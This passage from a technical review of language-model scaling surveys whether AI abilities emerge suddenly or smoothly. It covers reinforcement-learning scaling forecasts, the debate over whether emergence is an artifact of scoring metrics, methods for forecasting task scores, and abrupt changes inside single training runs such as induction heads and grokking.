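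Ceilings differed between recipes. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of one recipe varied by only about 0.02. Some recipes that led at low compute fell behind later. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted to its early results would not have predicted the results of a longer run. Predictability depends partly on engineers finding a stable recipe, and the successful forecasts come from recipes that had already proved stable.

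The forecasts also cover a much smaller increase in compute than those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of doubling the compute, whereas OpenAI extended its loss curve for GPT-4 by a factor of 10,000. Each reinforcement learning curve describes one model during one run. A larger model that Khatri and colleagues trained surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling, which they could not have predicted from the smaller model's curve.

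Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the same approach on problems unlike those used in training, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other was a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, which has no ceiling. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores and overall averages well but were less reliable for coding and planning. At step 200, a forecaster could have made a good guess about the next doubling of compute but could not have known whether a ceiling was near.

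Evidence from the largest companies is more limited. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents graphs of smooth gains from reinforcement learning, including on tasks outside the training set. However, it is a product announcement, and Meta acknowledges that reinforcement learning at this scale is notoriously unstable.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning may follow connected scaling laws. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pre-training loss consistently scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models trained on more text improved faster. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found power laws for the best model size and for settings such as the learning rate, but noted that there were few earlier studies. So far, reinforcement learning appears to scale smoothly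 under a stable training recipe, and forecasts have held over a short range.

### A fixed recipe and an average loss

Scaling experiments on loss are the strongest evidence for gradual progress. They cover an enormous range of compute, and researchers can predict the loss of large models before training them. Those predictions have mostly been close. But each scaling law applies to one training recipe, and much of the progress in AI has come from changing recipes. Meta says that nine months of work on its pre-training methods cut the compute needed to match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model by more than a factor of ten. If a company's training compute triples every year, that reduction is equivalent to about two years of growth. Meta's results would form two smooth curves when plotted against compute, one for each recipe, but could still jump from one release to the next.

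Christiano also said that large, frequent changes in method would count against his view. Meta's result is weak evidence of such changes, because it combines changes to the network design, the training method and the data, and Meta does not say how much each contributed. The result may reflect many modest improvements released together rather than one large discovery.

The other limit is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models and found quite different trends within that average. Differences between academic subjects shrank as compute grew, while differences between regional varieties of English grew or shrank depending on how many people speak them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in reasoning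 and in following instructions. Lourie, Hu and Cho found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a simple linear law closely described the link between loss and test scores in only 39% of cases.

Small differences in loss can also matter a great deal. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, yet Chinchilla's average on the MMLU exam questions was more than seven percentage points higher.

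An important ability could even appear without visibly moving the curve. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a model suddenly learns it, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by about 0.0005. For a model with a loss of 2, that is 0.025%, or an eighth of the error in Marin's forecast. Many such jumps at different model sizes could add up to a smooth curve, so Yudkowsky is still right that a smooth loss curve would not prove him wrong.

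## Scaling experiments on task scores and the metric-artifact argument

An important ability can appear without visibly changing the loss curve, so researchers also test a series of models on particular tasks and plot the scores against model size. These graphs are much less regular than graphs of loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this difference to the way a single day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

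Three-digit addition is a clear example of a sudden jump. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters get less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version gets 8% and the 175-billion version gets 80%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, the smaller versions of Gopher score under 30% and the full model scores 60%. A series of Google models that write computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but their success rate then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled once more.

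GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17. The model often got answers wrong by failing to carry a one, a mistake people can also make.

### Flat scores followed by a rise

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of curves like these. In most of the tests, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. The table shows the scale at which scores rose above chance on some of the tasks. LaMDA is a family of conversational models from Google.

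| Task | Model family | Largest model near chance (parameters) | Next model, clearly above chance | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 7 billion | 13 billion | 2 times |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 2 times |
| Unscrambling words | LaMDA | 68 billion | 137 billion | 2 times |
| Answering questions in Persian | PaLM | 8 billion | 62 billion | 8 times |
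| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 times |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 39 times |

The last column matters because scores could rise steadily across a gap in model size as wide as Gopher's or, on the word-meaning test, PaLM's, without the results showing it. Better evidence for a sharp rise comes from tasks on which one model failed and another only twice its size succeeded.

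Two of the authors also sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fit none of these categories, some because they had too few questions. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent less often than most, although they had supplied some of the first examples of emergence. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* added 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, along with prompting and training techniques that help only large models.

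The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. LaMDA needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 to score above zero on the arithmetic test. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. The shape of the curve varies too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes GPT-3's scores on the paper's word-scrambling tasks as growing smoothly with size, but Wei and colleagues count a similar task as emergent in LaMDA.

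### How steady gains can look like a leap

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps come from the scoring rule. They begin with the smooth loss curves of the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls with its number of parameters N as

loss = (N/c)^α

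where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But an exact-match test gives a mark only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The next table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy | Chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test |
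|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% | almost 0 |

Cutting the errors from five to three per answer raises accuracy by less than three percentage points, while removing most of the last error raises it by 55 points. The second column falls evenly throughout and is close to token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

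The last column shows how a small test makes the leap look sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred problems, so on a graph it appears unable to do the task. Wide gaps between model sizes add to the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get all of them right together, so its accuracy is higher than p^L. They use the formula as an approximation and note that it gives curves of roughly the right shape.

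Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model only has to choose one option. The usual rule gives a score of 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% therefore changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for such a question is the square of the probability assigned to the wrong option, improves only from 0.260 to 0.240.

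### Experiments with the scoring rule

If the argument is right, a jump should shrink when researchers rescore the same outputs with a less strict metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, exact-match accuracy on the longer answers stayed low and then rose sharply, while token edit distance for the same answers improved gradually. When they generated many more test problems, even the smallest model solved some of them. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

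This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that the original tests missed. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because OpenAI offered only four sizes of the model at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A jump within that gap would go undetected, just as a steady climb between two versions of Gopher would.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also analyzes published BIG-bench results, because most of the other models with reported emergent abilities could not be queried. Using the benchmark's breakthroughness formula, it finds possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple-choice grading account for more than 92% of the cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those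 two metrics, although BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways. For LaMDA, whose outputs are public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear under the Brier score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that some curves will jump by chance because there are so many to search. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

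"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produced emergence on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported it. As small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs grew larger, their average error fell smoothly. But the number of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff stayed flat and then jumped. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they received credit only for classifying a whole group of images correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language task.

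### The first replies

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still at chance, as it should if the metric argument is right. But on three of these tasks, which ask the model to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where scores began to rise sharply. Several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at that size too. They added that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

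The Brier score results only partly address the point about multiple-choice tasks. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the score on each question jumps from 0 to 1 at some model size. If those sizes differ across hundreds of questions, the average score still rises gradually. A sudden rise in the average therefore means that models began to rank the right option first on many questions at around the same size, which the scoring rule alone does not explain.

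After GPT-4's release, Jason Wei defended emergence at greater length in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei observes that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, even though 37 is closer than most wrong answers. Exact match may be harsh, but users often apply it. Miranda gives the opposing view in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), arguing that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because one slip does not mean that the pupil cannot add. Both are right, because partial credit is better for following how an ability develops and exact match is better for deciding whether to rely on it.

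Wei also gives cases that a change of metric seems unable to explain. On some tasks, such as Hindsight Neglect, scores get worse as models grow and then suddenly improve. This is a strong example because exact-match accuracy rises whenever p rises, so steady progress in p cannot produce a decline. Another example is a large kink in LaMDA's loss when it converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. This is less convincing because it comes from one task and one family of models, and a different random seed might have moved the kink.

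The gap between the two sides depends partly on which version of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues one reads. The May 2023 preprint asserted that researchers' choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the final version, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that this choice can explain them, and that the paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly concludes that the metric accounts for some cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures.

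### Smooth progress that nobody could have forecast

The dispute conflates whether the underlying change is smooth with whether anyone could have predicted the size at which a model would become useful for a task. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) separates these questions with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short time. Someone could predict that rise from measurements of the jumps, but not from a record of only whether the athlete cleared the hurdle.

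GPT-3's addition scores allow a rough answer to both questions. If accuracy is p^L, its logarithm equals −L times the loss per token, so the ratio of two models' log accuracies gives the ratio of their losses, whatever L is. Scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion imply that the loss on these sums fell about 11-fold while the model grew 13-fold. A power law through these two scores gives about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the "less than 1%" that Ganguli and colleagues report. A smooth curve can therefore fit all the scores, so addition may have improved smoothly. But by the law of Kaplan and colleagues, the same increase in size lowers the loss on ordinary text by only 18%, so nobody could have predicted the much faster improvement in addition from the average loss.

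Someone who had tested the smaller models on thousands of sums and chosen the right formula might have predicted GPT-3's score. OpenAI later did something close to this for GPT-4's programming scores, although only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve. In a LessWrong discussion titled "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", one critic objected that researchers can always find a smoothing metric after seeing the jump, and asked what anyone had predicted with such metrics beforehand. A defender answered that partial credit is a natural idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep improving without jumps on most benchmarks. That forecast is fair and testable, but it concerns the shape of the curve, not when a model will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a computer network.

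For that, a forecaster would also need to know how accurate the model must be. Windows on Theory argues that real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that people often cannot list the steps until they have done the task. To have an even chance of completing 100 steps without error, a model must be right 99.3% of the time at each step. For 1,000 steps, it must be right 99.93% of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a task takes 100 steps or 1,000 is therefore unsure of the required loss by a factor of ten. If the loss fell as fast with model size as it did in GPT-3's addition, the required model size would be uncertain by a factor of about 12. If the loss only halved with each tenfold increase in size, the factor would be about 2,000.

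In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." That goes further than his team's experiments allow. They showed that some jumps look smooth under another metric once the large models exist, but they did not use small models to forecast how a larger model would perform before it was trained. Wei considered it an open question whether smooth metrics could predict exact-match scores. Researchers were still working on it in late 2026, when *Hinted Scaling Laws* reported that testing small models with hints gave reliable forecasts for benchmarks on which those models score near zero.

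## Task scores that resist prediction after the metric is changed

Since 2023, several teams have examined whether these sudden rises remain when the scoring is less strict. Some disappeared, but others remained, and even scores without a sudden rise were often hard to predict.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them regularly during training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes got about the same score on a test at the same loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing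 until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer began to rise at the same threshold as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but this shows only that the models had become less confident in wrong answers, not that they had made the hidden progress that the metric argument predicts. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, added up over the options, and no model did better than that before the threshold. Falling confidence in wrong answers may also partly explain why LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score.

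The threshold is a bend in the curve, since scores climb gradually after it. A bend is still a serious problem for forecasters, because the flat part doesn't show where it will end. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and none clearly beat guessing on the four tests. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer. They didn't try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where answers are long and the metric argument should apply best.

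### Successes too rare for ordinary tests

An ordinary test does not detect a success rate of one in ten thousand. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by having a model answer the same question repeatedly until it had been right once or twice. They estimated its success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts it needed to be right r times. They usually capped the attempts at 100,000.

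They assumed, much as OpenAI had for GPT-4, that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

so a graph of log(−log P) against log N should be a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted this formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On the HumanEval programming exercises they predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. Luck probably played a part in that. Their three other forecasts missed by about 2, 3 and 19% of the true score, and all four reached only 2.6 times further in compute.

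On five of eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an artificial rule from a few examples, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, and the gap widened as the models grew. The other three tasks could not be classified because the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts. Repeated sampling had revealed progress in small models, but a forecast based on that progress would have been too low.

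Long chains of reasoning cannot explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the whole chain, so growth falls behind the formula. They suggest instead that a model may have two internal ways to solve a task, and that the better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fits the scores more closely, but it has more adjustable constants, and each task had only 20 questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real internal changes and measurement effects can occur together. For example, a model may gradually learn several component skills and then combine them into a new procedure, while the test records only a pass or a fail.

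### The probability placed on wrong answers

Repeated sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guesses are often right. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which scores on these tests stop being predictable. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and calculated how closely each question's score tracked training compute.

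On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the answer options reduced that share to 40% of the questions. Accuracy was even less correlated with compute, and using the Brier score instead did not restore the lost correlation.

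Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict even after the metric is changed, because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. The model is right if the three wrong answers get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 60%, so predicting the 40% exactly isn't enough to predict the score. Errors from ignoring the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because a wrong option changes the score only if it overtakes the right one. A fall in one wrong option's probability therefore doesn't make up for a rise in another's.

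This explains noisy curves better than it explains Du and colleagues' finding that models began to improve on many questions at about the same loss.

### How many tasks follow a simple law

Lourie and colleagues found that a simple law fits only 39% of cases, or 18 of 46 tasks, all from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Some of the other 28 tasks did not fit because scores rose suddenly. On others, larger models did worse, scores improved and then declined as models grew, or scores were very noisy or had no trend.

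Results on the same task can also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the study by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law in another study. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of loss.

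The 39% therefore partly reflects how well researchers run these experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and others report that even the scaling law for loss does not show up in very small models if researchers try only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 256 combinations, the law is accurate. Poor tuning also affects task scores, so better-tuned models might make more tasks predictable. The study did not test this by repeating the count of 46 tasks.

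### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Some of the irregularity comes from chance. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the exact-match metric had not created the split.

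The next table uses invented figures to show the effect. It assumes that a run scores 80% if it learns the skill and zero if it does not.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 16 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably see a jump from 0 to 80%, even though the chance of a successful run rose steadily with size. The addition experiments also had one real threshold. Very shallow networks never learned the skill, and successful runs first appeared at three layers, well before they became the norm.

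Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored close to zero and others 25% or more. The runs near zero did far worse than guessing, so they had failed to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question. The variation between runs is real, but it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. A version three times larger learned the multiple-choice format in every run.

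Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, confirmed the role of chance in ordinary language models. They studied ten seeds of the openly released Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times. Larger models learned them earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. These models are tiny by current standards. Companies rarely train their largest models more than once, so nobody outside those companies knows how much chance matters at that scale.

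### Why averages are smoother than their parts

Averaging over tasks has the same effect as averaging over seeds. If 100 tasks each jump from 0 to 60% at widely different model sizes, each jump raises the average by only 0.6 points. Random errors in the individual scores also partly cancel out. Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks were mostly irregular, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues note that Gadre's team found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks.

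The average stays smooth only if it has many parts and they don't all change together. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task with 16 separate outputs, and its average loss still fell in visible steps as it learned them one by one. Du and colleagues found four tests that share a threshold, and any average made up mainly of such tests would also bend. A smooth average across many benchmarks is therefore good evidence that abilities do not all arrive at once, but weak evidence about any one of them.

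### Forecasts of abilities that small models lack

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. They described each score by

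score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is how fast scores improve and E is the loss at which they start to. More fine-tuning examples raise E. By measuring this shift and extending it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, they estimated E for a model with no fine-tuning.

Researchers fitted the formula to partly and fully trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. They could make the forecast with 4.3 times less compute than it took to reach the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about half the compute on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test.

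A margin of 0.1 is generous, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model by that much takes about nine times as much compute. Losses on different texts are not strictly comparable, but a forecast could apparently count as a success even if its error was larger than the distance ahead it was predicting. Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They had no model of that size to test the prediction.

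Another approach learns from many past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of a run. The network uses the earlier scores and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 separate tokens, which hold information that the average loss discards. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves were given the true future loss. About 78% of outcomes fell within the ranges meant to contain 80% of them. Some of the scores were easy to predict because they barely changed. On MMLU, always guessing the average score would have missed by only 3.9 points.

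The longest-range results come from *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Its authors made problems easier by giving models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Without hints, models from the Delphi series scored close to zero on GSM8K until they used about 10²² operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so one formula could cover both:

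score = max(F, G + (A − G) × σ(aC + bH + c))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

The team used the third method on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families, including recent Qwen models that companies had trained further after pre-training, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The tests included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The team chose its formula after seeing how all the models behaved, so it did not make these predictions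 in advance.

### Reasoning models and the limits of forecasting

Reinforcement learning also creates apparent jumps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found an average success rate of about 60% on problems that models never solved before this training but could solve afterwards. It attributes the change to small gains at each step, which multiply over a long solution as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. The average leaves out problems that the models did not learn to solve, so it makes the overall change look sharper than it was.

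Learning the expected answer format can also look like a new ability, as it did in the Qwen2.5 experiment. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), about 86% of the growth in the internal features studied occurred in the first 50 training steps, and formatting changes came first. Reasoning improved more slowly, with accuracy under lenient marking rising from 30% to 41% over 2,000 steps. Strict marking that rejected badly formatted answers could have produced an early jump in scores.

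The table compares how far ahead researchers have forecast task scores.

| Study | What the forecaster needs | Longest reach in compute | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | Rare successes by small models | 2.6 times | 0.05 to 19% of the score |
| Snell and colleagues | Examples for fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Up to 0.1 in loss |
| Hu, Pan and colleagues | The first fifth of the same run | 5 times | 2 points |
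| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | Worked solutions | 1,000 times | 3 points in the best case |

Forecasts work best when the ability already has a test, the training recipe stays the same, and smaller models succeed at least occasionally or with help. Under those conditions, an error of a few percentage points now seems achievable even at long range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that further training after pre-training can shift task scores considerably with no change in pre-training compute, so a change of recipe can spoil the forecast. None of the four studies forecast the performance of agents on long tasks, although the hint method's developers expect it to work there too. To forecast a dangerous ability, someone would first have to write both the test and the worked solutions.

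## Sudden changes observed inside single training runs

Researchers can also save copies of a single model as it trains, called checkpoints, and test each one to see when an ability appears. If they can identify which internal parts produce the ability, they can use the same checkpoints to see whether those parts also formed suddenly.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

The best-known case is the formation of induction heads, which occurs early in the training of almost every language model. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads in different layers that work together. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the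 current token and raises the probability that the model predicts that earlier token next. For example, a story might mention "the Dursleys", which the model reads as "Durs" followed by "leys". When "Durs" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "leys" and makes the model more likely to predict it. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much models gained from context by comparing their loss on the 50th token of a passage with their loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At that difference, the model gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the average loss briefly fell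 faster, leaving a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Some predictions got worse during this period. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter".

One-layer models can't form the pair of heads, and they showed no such change. When the team altered the design so that a single layer could do the same job, the improvement appeared in one-layer models too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of the benefit from context. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the team had only about 15 checkpoints of each and did not try removing the heads. Some other change at the same time could have produced both the heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found that a sudden fall in loss in a small model also coincided with the formation of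 these circuits.

Someone comparing finished models would not see this jump, because large models go through it in roughly the first 1 or 2% of training, and models of very different sizes end up with about the same gain from context.

### Grokking

A network can also memorise its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with some entries left out. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It could barely fill in the missing entries until 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to do so almost perfectly. The improvement looks sudden on a logarithmic scale of steps, although it may have taken up most of the run.

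Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. It then scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly as

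score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the correct one would barely stand out. Using five helps because a wrong answer that comes close for one k usually falls well short for others.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints. In one test, they kept only the five chosen frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it performed. In another, they removed those frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples.

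| Passes through the data | Ordinary test loss | Five frequencies alone | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Poor | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Improving | The general method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Still improving | The network loses its memorised answers |

The general method had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before the test scores improved. The main cause was weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all parameters towards zero. The general method uses smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay gradually favours it. This network did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. Power and colleagues' network did generalise without weight decay, but that run took nearly a million steps.

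These measures are much better at explaining a jump than at forecasting one. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. They had no way to calculate in advance when the test loss would fall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same limitation in the field as of November 2026, where researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

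The long delay also depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the network had barely enough examples to learn the rule. At that point, removing another 1% of the data added 40 to 50% to the time needed. Nanda and colleagues found that with more data, training and test loss fell together, though still sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic. Longer training doesn't always help. The model in *Too Big to Think* (2025) scored about 98% on familiar kinds of sums but never got any of the held-out ones right.

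### Grammar in a language model

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a case closer to ordinary language. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to concentrate on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones on a test called BLiMP. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics, so the use of a discontinuous metric doesn't explain them.

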